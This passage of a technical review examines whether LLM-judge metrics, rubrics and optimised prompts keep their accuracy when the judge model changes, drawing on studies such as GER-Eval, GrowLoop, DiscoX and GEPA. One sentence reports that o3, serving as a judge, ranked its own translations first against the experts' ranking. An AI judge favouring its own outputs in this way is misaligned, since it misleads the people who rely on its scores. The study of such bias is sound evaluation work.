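| Task | Single criterion, Qwen3-32B | G-Eval, Qwen3-32B | Single criterion, GPT-4o-mini | G-Eval, GPT-4o-mini |
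|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpDA, fluency | 0.521 | 0.364 | 0.510 | 0.534 |
| SimpDA, meaning | 0.590 | 0.397 | 0.551 | 0.570 |
| SimpEval | 0.229 | 0.184 | 0.324 | 0.279 |

When judging fluency, G-Eval is 0.157 worse than single-criterion judging if both use Qwen3-32B, but 0.024 better if both use GPT-4o-mini. A team that chose G-Eval based on its GPT-4o-mini results would therefore have the weaker method after switching to Qwen3-32B. The pattern is similar for meaning. On SimpEval, however, G-Eval is 0.045 worse with either model, so the effect of changing the model on this comparison depends on the task.

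This comparison is evidence that the best scoring method can depend on the model. It does not measure the transfer gap, because each model used criteria generated for it. It also does not isolate the cause, because G-Eval differs from single-criterion judging in both its written evaluation steps and its use of probabilities.

Some models do not return all the probabilities a metric needs. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of judges that grade images as well as text, Gemini 2.5 Flash returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers assigned a probability of 0.00001 to any score missing from that list. If a new judge returns no probabilities, the team has to change the scoring method before using the model.

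### Means, standard deviations and weights

After a swap, the metric still standardises each criterion with the old judge's mean m and standard deviation d. Suppose the new judge's scores are a straight-line function of the old ones, s′ = a + b × s. If z is the old standardised score, the new one is

(s′ − m) / d = b × z + a constant.

The constant is the same for every output, so it doesn't change their order. A judge that is half a point stricter on everything therefore leaves tau unchanged, although it can fail outputs that should pass. The factor b is a bigger problem because it multiplies the criterion's weight. If the new judge's scores have a quarter of the old judge's spread, the criterion counts for a quarter of what it should.

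In this invented example, human raters prefer product description X to product description Y. The metric scores each description on two criteria, the absence of product weaknesses and the use of customer reviews. For simplicity, it adds the two scores with equal weight.

| Judge | X | Y | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 4 + 2 = 6 | 2 + 3 = 5 | X |
| New judge, compressed scale | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 | 3 + 3 = 6 | Y |
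| New judge, different reading | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 3 = 7 | Y |

In the second row, the new judge ranks the descriptions in the same order as the old one on each criterion, and the only change is that the difference on the first criterion has narrowed from 2 points to 0.5. Multiplying those scores by 4 and subtracting 10 turns 3.5 and 3 back into 4 and 2, and X wins again. A refit does this rescaling automatically, so the team can keep its prompts.

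In the third row, the new judge applies the first criterion differently. AutoMetrics' criterion "Avoidance of Weaknesses" penalises "hedging language" as well as product flaws. Suppose X describes a cream that "suits most skin types". The old judge treats this as an ordinary description, but the new one counts "most" as hedging and lowers the score to 2. Y now leads on both criteria, so no positive weights can put X first. If this happened on many outputs, a refit could reduce the criterion's weight or drop it, but the metric would then lose something people care about. It would be better to rewrite the criterion to make clear to the new judge what counts as hedging.

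The first kind of problem arises only if the spread of scores changes more on some criteria than on others, because shrinking every criterion equally would leave the order unchanged. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) reports on five judges that graded customer-support agents on five criteria. The judges' standard deviations differed more on efficiency and on following the required workflow than on the other criteria, so swapping one of these judges for another could change the effective weights. Gemma-4-31B also gave the highest average on every criterion, but that alone would not affect a ranking.

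In Sunkavalli's essay data, the judges' typical error before recalibration was 191 points out of 1,000. Correcting each judge's average score with 100 human-scored essays reduced the error to 160, and correcting the spread of its scores as well reduced it to 154. Most of the error remained because the judges' scores for individual essays still differed from the human scores. Some of that difference may be noise in the human scores, but recalibration cannot remove real differences in how a judge evaluates an essay.

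The effect on pass/fail decisions was larger. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, and recalibration cut this to 10%. It also raised the share that wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Recalibrating is worth doing for a team that applies a pass mark to its metric, even when tau has not changed.

### Parsing

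How reliably a parser extracts the score from the judge's reply can also depend on the model. Leiter and Eger's parser took the last label or number in each reply. It found no score in 12.7% of replies in their main experiment and up to 22.3% in later tests. They replaced each missing score with the average for that prompt template, regardless of the output's quality. A model that often failed to follow the requested format therefore lost agreement with the human raters even if its judgment was sound. Some of the format preferences in their results may reflect these missing scores rather than differences in grading quality.

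Missing scores are less common with newer models. Sunkavalli's parser extracted a score from every reply that entered the analysis, for all 12 judges. A wrong score is harder to notice than a missing one. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* describes how a careless parser could mistake the number in "Step 2" or "5 charts" for the score when a judge writes out its reasoning before its verdict. The paper's own parser searched for the word "Score" first, and a manual check of 300 extracted scores found no errors. A team can make the same check after a swap and repair a faulty parser without collecting new ratings or changing the prompt.

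### Selection on few ratings

Prompts, examples and criteria all enter the metric through selection: the program tries many candidates and keeps the ones that do best on the rated outputs. A candidate's result on those outputs has three parts:

measured tau = general quality + fit to this judge + luck with these ratings.

The program selects the metric by its total alone, so the winner tends to be above average on all three components. The advantage from luck disappears on new outputs, even if the judge stays the same. When the judge changes, the metric loses whatever part of its fit to the old judge the new one doesn't share. Only this second loss is evidence that the metric is specific to its judge.

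An invented example shows how easily the two get mixed up. Suppose a program picks the best of 17 prompts, whose average tau is 0.25 with either judge. The three parts vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations of 0.06 for general quality, 0.04 for fit and 0.08 for luck. The last figure is about what chance produces with 80 untied outputs. The standard deviation of the total is

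√(0.06² + 0.04² + 0.08²) = 0.108.

On average, the best of 17 lies 1.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is 0.193 here. This advantage divides in proportion to the squared standard deviations: 0.060 comes from general quality, 0.027 from fit and 0.107 from luck. If the new judge shares none of the old one's quirks, the winning prompt can expect these results:

| Outputs | Judge | Expected tau |
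|---|---|---|
| The ones used for selection | Old | 0.443 |
| New | Old | 0.337 |
| New | New | 0.310 |

A team that compares the earlier 0.443 with the 0.310 it measures using the new judge will see a loss of 0.133, but changing the judge caused only 0.027 of it. The example probably exaggerates the part due to luck, because real candidates are scored on the same outputs and so share some of their luck. The relevant comparison is still between the last two rows.

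The AutoMetrics results show how much luck can matter when metrics are selected using few ratings. On CoGym, with 37 training plans, a version that used only generated metrics reached a tau of 0.433 on validation data. Adding the existing metrics from MetricBank gave the program more candidates to choose from but lowered tau to 0.329. Ryan and colleagues suspect that some of the added metrics matched the few training ratings by chance. Both versions used the same judge, so a change of model cannot explain the drop. Leiter and Eger guarded against such chance matches by testing their nine best prompts on new data.

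With 320 ratings in the invented example, the standard deviation of luck falls to 0.04, and the winner's advantage from luck drops from 0.107 to 0.035. Its advantage from fit rises from 0.027 to 0.035, because the program now selects more reliably for prompts that suit the old judge. A larger set of ratings therefore produces a better metric, but that metric may lose slightly more accuracy when the judge changes.

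## Can one model apply a rubric that another model wrote?

When a team swaps its judge, the new model has to apply criteria and rubrics that the old one wrote. Models can interpret the same wording differently, and if they did so often enough, a rubric would work only with the model that wrote it. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) reports the most direct test of this.

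The GER-Eval framework separates writing a rubric from using it. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mixtral-8x22B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B each wrote criteria for four tasks: chatbot answers (HelpSteer2), news summaries (SummEval), summaries of biomedical papers (SumPubMed) and conversational replies (USR). Every criterion had a name, description, scale and scoring instruction. For chatbot answers, GPT-4o proposed "Creativity", scored from 1 (not creative) to 5 (highly creative). The models then scored 50 outputs per task.

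### Each model with its own rubric

Each model applied its own rubric twice, once with the rubric alone and once with scored examples added to the prompt. Depending on the model and task, the two sets of scores agreed in 41% to 92% of cases, and their correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.95. Only 8 of the 20 correlations in Siro and colleagues' table are above 0.8, although they describe the correlations as above 0.8 in most settings.

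They also conclude that models interpret their own rubrics better than human-written ones. Their figures give this little support. The five models repeated the exercise with the rubrics that human raters had used, and the table shows the average correlation between the two sets of scores:

| Task | Model's own rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SummEval | 0.81 | 0.71 |
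| SumPubMed | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| USR | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The models were more consistent with their own rubrics only on SummEval, and were much more consistent with the human-written rubric on USR. These figures measure whether a model repeats its own scores when the prompt changes, not whether people would agree with those scores.

### The same rubric with other models

To test transfer, Siro and colleagues had the other models apply the rubrics that GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B had written for USR and SumPubMed. They did not test the transfer of rubrics written by the remaining three models, or use the other two tasks.

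They measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the criteria in each rubric. The last row shows how much the five models agreed when they applied the human-written rubrics without examples.

| Author of the rubric | USR | SumPubMed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.73 to 0.81 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
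| GPT-4o | 0.39 to 0.78 | −0.11 to 0.18 |
| Humans | 0.55 to 0.74 | 0.00 to 0.26 |

On USR, the models agreed more closely when they used Llama's rubric than when they used the human one. GPT-4o's rubric produced more mixed results, with low agreement on creativity (0.39) and humour (0.49). Both model-written rubrics include coherence, engagement and relevance, and agreement on each was higher with Llama's version. For relevance, alpha was 0.73 with Llama's version and 0.53 with GPT-4o's. How consistently different models apply a criterion can therefore depend on its definition, even when the name is the same.

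On SumPubMed, the models hardly agreed. Rank correlations between them ranged from −0.19 to 0.45, and 52 of the 56 were within the range that chance commonly produces with 50 summaries. The models agreed just as poorly when they applied the human-written rubric, so the problem cannot be that another model wrote the criteria. With that rubric and no examples, their scores on individual criteria also correlated poorly with human ratings, at −0.26 to 0.19. A metric built from these judges would therefore have had little accuracy even before a swap.

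One likely reason is that the models could not judge biomedical content well, as Siro and colleagues suggest. The scores may also have varied too little to rank the summaries. GPT-4o's two sets of scores on SumPubMed agreed in 92% of cases but had a correlation of only 0.53, which can happen when most summaries get the same score. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on such texts.

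The paper concludes that models apply each other's rubrics least consistently, but it measures consistency in two different ways. It checks whether a model repeats its scores when using its own rubric, but whether different models give similar scores when using another model's rubric. Different models would disagree to some extent whoever wrote the rubric, so a fair test compares how well the same models agree with each other on rubrics by different authors, as in the table above.

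GER-Eval does not measure the transfer gap either, because Siro and colleagues did not optimise the rubrics they exchanged or check them against human ratings.

### The claim that rubrics are model-specific

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), draws a stronger conclusion from GER-Eval. It calls the practice of writing rubrics once and applying them to all models "methodologically flawed". The survey cites only GER-Eval for this, and the results on USR contradict the claim as a general rule. The results on SumPubMed support a narrower warning that judges that agree on one kind of text may not agree on another.

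Other evidence in the survey suggests that much of a rubric's quality is not specific to a model, so a rubric that does badly with a new judge may be a poor rubric for any judge. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment in which replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved the accuracy of several leading models by 27% on average. In another, carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a set of difficult comparisons from 55.6% to 42.9%.

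The survey also divides judging errors into those caused by the judge, which persist when the prompt changes, and those caused by the prompt, which persist when the judge changes. This division is too simple, because the size of a prompt's effect can depend on the judge. For example, reversing the numbers on a scale affected GPT-4o-mini much more than Qwen3.5-27B.

### An optimised rubric on a second judge

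*GrowLoop* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation of a team with a tuned metric. The team, at Alibaba's mapping service Amap, wanted to measure how human-like a chatbot's replies are. Three experts rated replies as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). For tuning, the team selected 50 conversations with four replies each, in which the experts had all agreed on the rating of every reply.

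GrowLoop uses two rubrics. A safety rubric gives a reply zero if it has a fatal problem, such as invented facts or harmful advice. A quality rubric with 18 criteria scores the other replies. To optimise the rubrics, the program has a judge score the 200 replies and compares the scores with the experts' ratings. It then looks for a common cause behind the disagreements, revises the rubric and repeats the process. The judge throughout was Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Its agreement with the experts on quality rose from 65.4% to 86.6% in ten rounds.

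The team then gave the finished rubrics to Claude Opus 4.6:

| Agreement with the experts | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 96.2% |
| Quality | 85.7% | 81.8% |
| Combined | 86.0% | 83.6% |

In the earlier notation, 86.0% is A(old,old) and 83.6% is A(old,new), with agreement measured as the share of matching verdicts instead of tau. Swapping the model lowered agreement by 2.4 percentage points, or about five replies out of 200, which is too few to establish a real loss. Claude did slightly better on safety and worse on quality, which leaves more room for interpretation.

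Lin and colleagues did not test the original rubric with Claude, so Claude's gain from the optimised one is unknown. If Claude had also started at 65.4% on quality, it would have kept about four fifths of Gemini's gain. They also did not optimise a rubric for Claude. Such a rubric might have reached 84% or 95%, and only 95% would be a strong reason to reoptimise.

The test data probably made both judges look better than they would in use. The program had tuned the rubrics on the same 200 replies, so chance patterns in the ratings could have helped Claude as well as Gemini. These replies were also unusually clear cases. In a later set of 712 replies, the experts were unanimous on only 51.1%. Lin and colleagues used that set to compare GrowLoop with other methods, but not to compare the two judges.

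The way GrowLoop revises a rubric may have helped the rubric work with a second judge. In one conversation, the user repeatedly tells the chatbot to stop talking, and it replies that it will keep the user company quietly. The experts rated this reply 1, but Gemini rated it 2 because it was relevant to the topic. The program changed the length criterion to compare a reply with the user's request instead of the topic. The new wording also corrected the same error in another conversation written to test it. A second judge can apply this principle too, whereas an instruction that only told Gemini to be stricter might not suit a different model.

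The program also limits the rubric's length and accepts a revision only if it resolves other disagreements besides the one that prompted it. These rules should reduce overfitting to individual replies. They offer less protection against overfitting to Gemini, because the program would still accept a revision that corrects for a misreading Gemini makes in many conversations.

### A designed metric with three judges

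The loss was larger for Metric-S, which grades long, specialised translations between Chinese and English (*DiscoX*; Zhao, Wen and colleagues, 2025). The judge looks for errors in accuracy, fluency and style using separate prompts, then uses another prompt to remove errors it has counted twice. The metric subtracts points for each remaining error according to its severity, from a maximum of 60 for accuracy and 20 each for fluency and style.

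Experts wrote a list of checkpoints for every source text. One checkpoint for a literary text requires a Chinese word to be translated as "Ditan Park" or "the park", not "garden". People designed the prompts and weights, and no program searched for the versions that worked best with a particular judge. Metric-S therefore shows how a detailed rubric behaves with different judges, but it is only indirect evidence about metrics tuned by a prompt optimiser.

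The team tested three judges on a sample of 50 cases. The system column shows how often the metric agreed with experts on which of two translation systems was better, and the text column shows how often it agreed with them on individual translations. XCOMET-QE, the baseline, is a neural network trained to grade translations.

| Metric | Systems | Individual texts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-S, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.0% | 55.6% | 70.3% |
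| Metric-S, o3-high | 70.0% | 46.4% | 58.2% |
| Metric-S, DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| XCOMET-QE | 40.0% | 29.4% | 34.7% |

Metric-S beat the baseline with every judge, but replacing Gemini with o3 or DeepSeek-R1 lowered its score by about 12 points and its lead by a third. Zhao and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that the metric's strength lies in its design. An experiment that kept Gemini as the judge supports this view. Merging the prompts into one detailed prompt lowered the average from 70.3% to 55.9%, slightly below the full design's average with o3 or DeepSeek-R1. Using one simple prompt lowered it to 24.9%.

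The 12-point loss could have several causes. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 may be worse at judging translations, in which case reoptimising would not help much. If the designers refined their prompts while using Gemini, the prompts may also suit Gemini better than the other judges. The weights may matter too, because nobody adjusted them for the other two judges and the result depends heavily on them. With Gemini, giving the three categories equal weight lowered the average to 48.2%.

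The scores for four of the translation models show two further problems:

| Scored by | Gemini 2.5 Pro's translations | Claude 4's | o3-high's | DeepSeek-R1's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 61.35 | 57.45 | 51.70 | 51.25 |
| Metric-S with Gemini | 69.66 | 67.90 | 62.96 | 67.82 |
| Metric-S with DeepSeek-R1 | 64.70 | 64.86 | 62.50 | 63.04 |
| Metric-S with o3 | 74.96 | 71.10 | 77.54 | 72.78 |

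o3 ranked its own translations first, although the experts had put them third. Detailed checkpoints did not prevent this. DeepSeek-R1's scores differed by only 2.4 points, compared with 10.1 for the experts, so even small errors could change its ranking.

Zhao and colleagues later adopted Gemini 3 Pro as the judge and also gave the translation models more detailed instructions. DeepSeek-R1's score as a translator rose from 46.06 to 73.90. Because both the judge and the translations changed, this comparison cannot show how much of the increase came from the new judge.

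### Specific questions and yes/no answers

If judges disagree about what a score of 4 means, one remedy is to replace the scale with yes/no questions, as CheckEval (2024) does. According to *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025), CheckEval builds its checklist by breaking broad criteria into narrower ones, adding variations and filtering the results.

*Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges agree more when they use such checklists. The researchers created reports on the security of imaginary computer systems, 24 of them correct and 48 with a planted flaw, such as a missing or invented finding. Because they had written the flaws, they knew the right verdict for each report. The judges were Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5.

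With six hand-written yes/no checks for each system, the three judges passed between 95.8% and 100% of the correct reports. When they instead used a general 1-to-5 scale covering qualities such as completeness, and a report needed a 5 to pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%. A pass mark that suits one judge can therefore be far too strict for another, even within one model family.

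The hand-written checks had a yes/no format and were also much more specific than the general scale, so either difference could explain the better agreement. When Sonnet scored each of those checks from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark, it still passed 95.8% of the correct reports. The specific content therefore seems to matter more than the format, provided the pass mark does not depend on how readily a judge gives the top score.

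The judges differed most noticeably on matters that their instructions left open. When asked for a verdict without any criteria, all three passed every correct report, but they also passed most reports with a missing finding (75.0% for Opus, 83.3% for Haiku and 100% for Sonnet). With a specific check for completeness, the judges no longer have to decide for themselves whether a missing finding should fail a report.

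Among these studies, rubrics carried over best when they named content that the judge could check and dealt with a subject that all the judges understood. This fits RubricEval's finding that judges' scores moved closer together when they checked one requirement at a time. The evidence is thin, since Asgari and colleagues used judges from one company and reports with unusually clear errors. Nobody has yet optimised two metrics that differ only in whether they include specific checks, and then tested both with a new judge.

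### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Asgari and colleagues also had Opus write twelve yes/no checks for each system. With these checks, all three judges failed nearly every report, passing between 0% and 4.2% of the correct ones. They applied the checks consistently, but many checks were for things the task did not require, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

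A report had to pass every check, so small errors added up. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct reports, and the errors are independent, only

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of the correct reports pass. For a related set of model-written checks, allowing one failed check per report raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6% to 69.4%. This is a form of refit, because it changes the rule for combining the answers and leaves the judge and the wording alone.

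The same problem appeared with human labels. Of the answers that annotators had judged faithful to their sources, Sonnet passed 80.6% when asked for an overall verdict but only 41.2% when given ten general checks. In many cases, a check forbade conclusions that went beyond the source, but the annotators had accepted modest ones. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) likewise found that checklists do not always improve an evaluation.

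GER-Eval shows a milder version of this gap. When the five models rated conversational replies on the human-written criterion "natural", without examples, alpha between them was 0.55, but each model's correlation with human ratings was only 0.25 to 0.38. Alpha and correlation are not directly comparable, but a team that checked only whether its old and new judges agreed would overestimate how well either one matched human ratings.

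A team can also make a rubric worse by asking a model to improve it without human ratings. When Asgari and colleagues had a model review the hand-written security checks, it added requirements, such as that reports include advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%.

Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, offer another way to find out whether a model-written rubric measures what experts care about. They edit a response until it satisfies one rubric, then check whether its score on another rubric changes too. Suppose a medical answer meets six of an expert's ten criteria. A model makes the smallest edits needed to satisfy every criterion in a generated rubric, and the answer then meets eight of the expert's criteria. The transfer is

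(8 − 6) / 4 = 0.5,

because the edit fixed half of the four failures. The method also works in reverse, with edits that make the answer fail every criterion. In that case, the transfer is the net share of criteria met at the start that the answer no longer meets.

The team took 105 health questions that had expert rubrics and had Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Opus-5 write rubrics for the same questions. GPT-5.6-Terra answered the questions and edited its answers, and Gemini 3.8 Flash judged all the answers.

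| Edit to the answer | Effect on the other rubric |
|---|---|
| Pass every generated criterion | Fixed 11% of failures on the expert rubric with Opus-5's rubric; no clear gain with the other two |
| Pass every expert criterion | Clear gain only on Qwen3.8-27B's rubric |
| Fail every generated criterion | Expert rubric lost 55–70% of the criteria it had passed |
| Fail every expert criterion | Generated rubrics lost 40–65% of the criteria they had passed |

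Generated rubrics were thus fairly good at detecting that an answer had become worse, but satisfying them did little to make it better by the experts' standards. More familiar measures, such as the correlation between scores on the two rubrics, did not reveal this difference and gave moderate results for all three rubric writers.

The asymmetry is partly due to the size of the edits. Making an answer pass an entire rubric changed about 100 words on average, while making it fail changed about 300 and cut the answer to 42–62% of its original length. That much damage would lower the score on almost any sensible rubric. But a similar pattern appeared when the team edited answers for one criterion at a time, which kept them close to their original length. When an answer was edited to meet a generated criterion it had failed, its score on the expert rubric did not change for 82–87% of criteria,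 compared with 47–57% when it was edited to fail a criterion it had met.

Skalnes and colleagues found that the choice of model to write the rubric matters even when the judge stays the same. Edits made to satisfy Opus-5's rubrics fixed 11 percentage points more of the initial failures on the expert rubric than edits made to satisfy Qwen3.8-27B's. A gain from reoptimising with a stronger model may therefore come from better criteria rather than a closer match with the judge. The study used one judge throughout, so it did not test whether a rubric carries over to another judge.

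## Do other optimised prompts keep their gains when the model or the judge changes?

Hardly anyone has optimised a metric for one judge and then run it with another. Researchers have often moved optimised prompts between models for coding, question answering and classification, where a known right answer makes the results easy to check. These experiments are relevant because they use the same optimisers, including GEPA and MIPROv2, and because grading is also a task that a prompt describes. Some prompts kept most of their benefit on a new model, while others did worse than unoptimised prompts.

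### Model drifting

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, call the problem "model drifting". They define it as the transfer gap with the opposite sign: the new model's score with the old model's best prompt, minus its score with its own. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the best prompts for two models gave these results:

| Prompt optimised for | Run with GPT-5 | Run with Llama-3.1-70B |
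|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 99.39% | 68.70% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.95% | 79.47% |

The transfer gap is 10.77 points on Llama and 2.44 on GPT-5. Their sum, 13.21, is the measure used earlier to test whether a metric is specific to its judge, and here it shows that the prompts suit the models they were optimised for. GPT-5 solves nearly every problem anyway, so an unsuitable prompt could not lower its score much. Llama scored 68.7% with both GPT-5's prompt and the default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt neither helped nor harmed it. Transfer is no safer within a model family. When Wang and colleagues moved prompts between models of different sizes, such as Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B, relative losses reached 50–70% on a harder set of problems.

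Their remedy is to translate the old model's prompt for the new model. For each of 54 practice tasks, a program searches for the best prompt for each model. In each search, GPT-5 reads the model's failed answers, rewrites the prompt and keeps the versions that score best. GPT-5 then compares the pairs of prompts and summarises how they differ. For a new task, it uses this summary to rewrite the old prompt, without test data for that task.

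On o3, the unchanged prompt from GPT-4o averaged 63.5% over five coding benchmarks, the translated prompt 69.0%, and a prompt optimised directly for o3 69.8%. Translation therefore brought most of the benefit of reoptimising. However, the unchanged prompt was a general one that "can also be viewed as a default prompt", according to the paper. The comparison therefore shows that adapting a prompt to o3 helps, but not that a prompt tuned for GPT-4o loses its gains on o3.

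A test on Terminal-Bench, a set of 80 command-line tasks, did start from a tuned prompt. Optimising the prompt raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15% to 18.75%, but the same prompt gave o3 no improvement over the default. GPT-4o's gain was only three tasks, so there was little to transfer. Wang and colleagues did not try translation on judge prompts.

### Better than a plain prompt, or as good as a native one?

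A prompt can help a new model a great deal and still fall short of a native prompt, meaning one optimised for that model. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, measured both. They optimised prompts for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. All the scores below are for GPT-4.1 Mini:

| Task | Plain prompt | GEPA, tuned for Qwen3-8B | GEPA, native | MIPROv2, native |
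|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 38.00 | 65.67 | 69.00 | 58.00 |
| HoVer (checking claims against several documents) | 46.33 | 54.67 | 51.67 | 48.33 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private data) | 78.57 | 90.05 | 94.47 | 83.37 |
| IFBench (following precise instructions) | 47.79 | 49.83 | 52.72 | 49.15 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 49.33 | 52.67 | 59.33 | 51.33 |
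| LiveBench-Math | 58.20 | 59.31 | 64.13 | 61.84 |
| Average | 53.03 | 62.03 | 65.22 | 58.67 |

Prompts optimised on Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9.0 points, nearly as much as the 9.6 points they had added on Qwen3-8B itself. Prompts that GEPA optimised directly on GPT-4.1 Mini added 12.2 points, so the transferred prompts achieved about three quarters of that gain.

The choice of optimiser mattered more than the choice of model. On GPT-4.1 Mini, prompts that MIPROv2 had tuned for that model averaged 3.4 points less than prompts GEPA had tuned for Qwen. A team with a metric from a weak optimiser might therefore gain more from changing the optimiser than from rerunning the same one on a new judge.

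The share of the gain that transferred varied widely between tasks. On HotpotQA, the transferred prompts kept 27.7 of 31.0 points, but on the two mathematics sets they kept only 3.3 of 10.0 and 1.1 of 5.9. One likely reason is that the plain HotpotQA prompt left out more of what the model needed to know. For the second search, it only named the inputs and the output, while the native GEPA prompt told the model to look for whatever the first search had missed. For example, if a summary covers a small parish but the question asks for the population of the wider region, the model should search for the region. Most models can use such advice. A mathematics problem already states what to do, so there is less for an optimiser to add.

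In a smaller experiment, prompts written for one model also helped a larger and a smaller model. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026), researchers trained a model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a bracket-matching task, these prompts also raised the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro from 72.5% to 80% and the smaller Flash-Lite from 42.5% to 47.5%. The researchers call these results preliminary. The comparison includes no prompts optimised for Pro or Flash-Lite, so it shows only that the transferred prompts beat a plain one.

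### Eleven models on one classification task

The gains did not carry over in the largest of these experiments. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used GEPA to optimise a separate prompt for each of 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The task, taken from the ANLI data set, was to decide whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. They then gave each model the prompts optimised for the other ten and tested all 110 combinations on 400 items.

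On average, transferred prompts were slightly worse than no optimisation, with accuracy 1.4 points lower than with the receiving model's plain prompt. Model A's prompt could help model B even if B's prompt did not help A. These figures do not measure the transfer gap, which would require a comparison with each model's native prompt.

On average, the prompts changed about 38 of a model's 400 answers (9.6%), with a net loss of five or six correct ones. With that many changes, chance alone can move a single pair's accuracy by about 3 points. The average over 110 pairs is more reliable than any one of them, although all the pairs share the same 400 items.

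Chlenski and colleagues also tested whether a prompt moves the new model's judgements towards those of the old one. If it does, a swapped metric might reproduce some of the old judge's mistakes. Across items, they correlated the difference in confidence between the two models under plain prompts with the change in the new model's confidence under the old model's prompt. The average correlation was 0.71 for Qwen-14B and −0.09 for Llama-8B.

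The higher figure, 0.71, probably overstates the effect. Both quantities subtract the new model's original confidence, so both are higher for items where that confidence happened to be unusually low. This produces a positive correlation even for a prompt unrelated to the old model. Measuring the same correlation for unrelated prompts would show how much of the 0.71 comes from this shared subtraction.

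### Six optimisers on chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) found more transfer, but it varied widely. The researchers ran six optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for training and another 559 for testing. They then gave the best prompt from each of seven models to the other seven models. The eighth model's best prompt was the original one, so it only received prompts. In 31 of the 49 pairs, the transferred prompt did better than the receiving model's plain prompt. It did worse in 16 and made no difference in two.

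Much of the positive balance comes from the prompt optimised on Jev 1.13, a weak player that picks from a list of legal moves instead of writing text. That prompt improved all seven other models, by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. Without it, the count is 24 improvements, 16 losses and two ties. DeepSeek V4 Pro benefited most, rising from 14.49% to 17.59%, or from about 81 solved puzzles to 98. The best of the six optimisers averaged only 16.28% when run directly on DeepSeek, so the transfer gap was negative in this case.

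The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but made five of the seven other models worse, so a large gain on the old judge does not mean that a prompt will transfer. The difference may lie in what the prompts contain. Jev did best with GEPA, which wrote long explanations of how to choose a move. Flash Lite gained little from GEPA and much more from optimisers that added solved puzzles to the prompt. But this compares only two prompts. Lesort and colleagues also chose every prompt by its score on the test puzzles they used to measure transfer, so some prompts may have suited those puzzles by chance.

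Reoptimising was not reliable either. Four of the eight models, including GPT-4o Mini, showed no significant gain with any optimiser. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 31.7% to 23.2% when one optimiser added examples. In tests by Wang and colleagues, MIPROv2 lowered o4-mini's score on a set of basic programming problems from 79% to 16%. A team that reoptimises its metric should therefore keep the old version until the new one does better on fresh ratings.

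### Prompts cut to the minimum

An optimiser can also make a prompt specific to one model by removing text that this model happens not to need. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) tested an extreme case. The prompt contained a 1,749-character worked example of turning a request for a Python function into a logical formula. A program deleted pieces of the example and kept each deletion only if the model still gave the same formulas for two test requests. On average, it removed 65% of the characters.

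The team repeated this for six models at two temperature settings, which control how random a model's replies are. They then ran each shortened prompt ten times on each of the other models.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with usable output | 22 of 30 | 28 of 30 |
| Average accuracy of those pairs | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Average accuracy if failures count as zero | 57% | 70% |
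| Pairs with perfect accuracy | 8 | 7 |

Most prompts worked on other models, but many lost accuracy. Qwen-2.5-32B's prompt at temperature 0 had about 63 tokens and failed on all five other models. At temperature 0.5, its prompt had about 97 tokens and reached 93.4% on the others. Longer prompts generally transferred better, but length alone does not explain the failures. Llama-3.3-70B's prompt at temperature 0 had only 29 tokens and still produced usable output on four of the five other models.

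Some models did better with another model's prompt than with their own. Qwen-2.5-72B reproduced 90.8% of the expected result with its own shortened prompt and 100% with the shortened prompts from three other models. The test used only two requests, so these percentages are weak evidence about other inputs. Trimming a judge prompt to save money can remove wording that the current judge does not need but its replacement does.

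### Guidance and corrections

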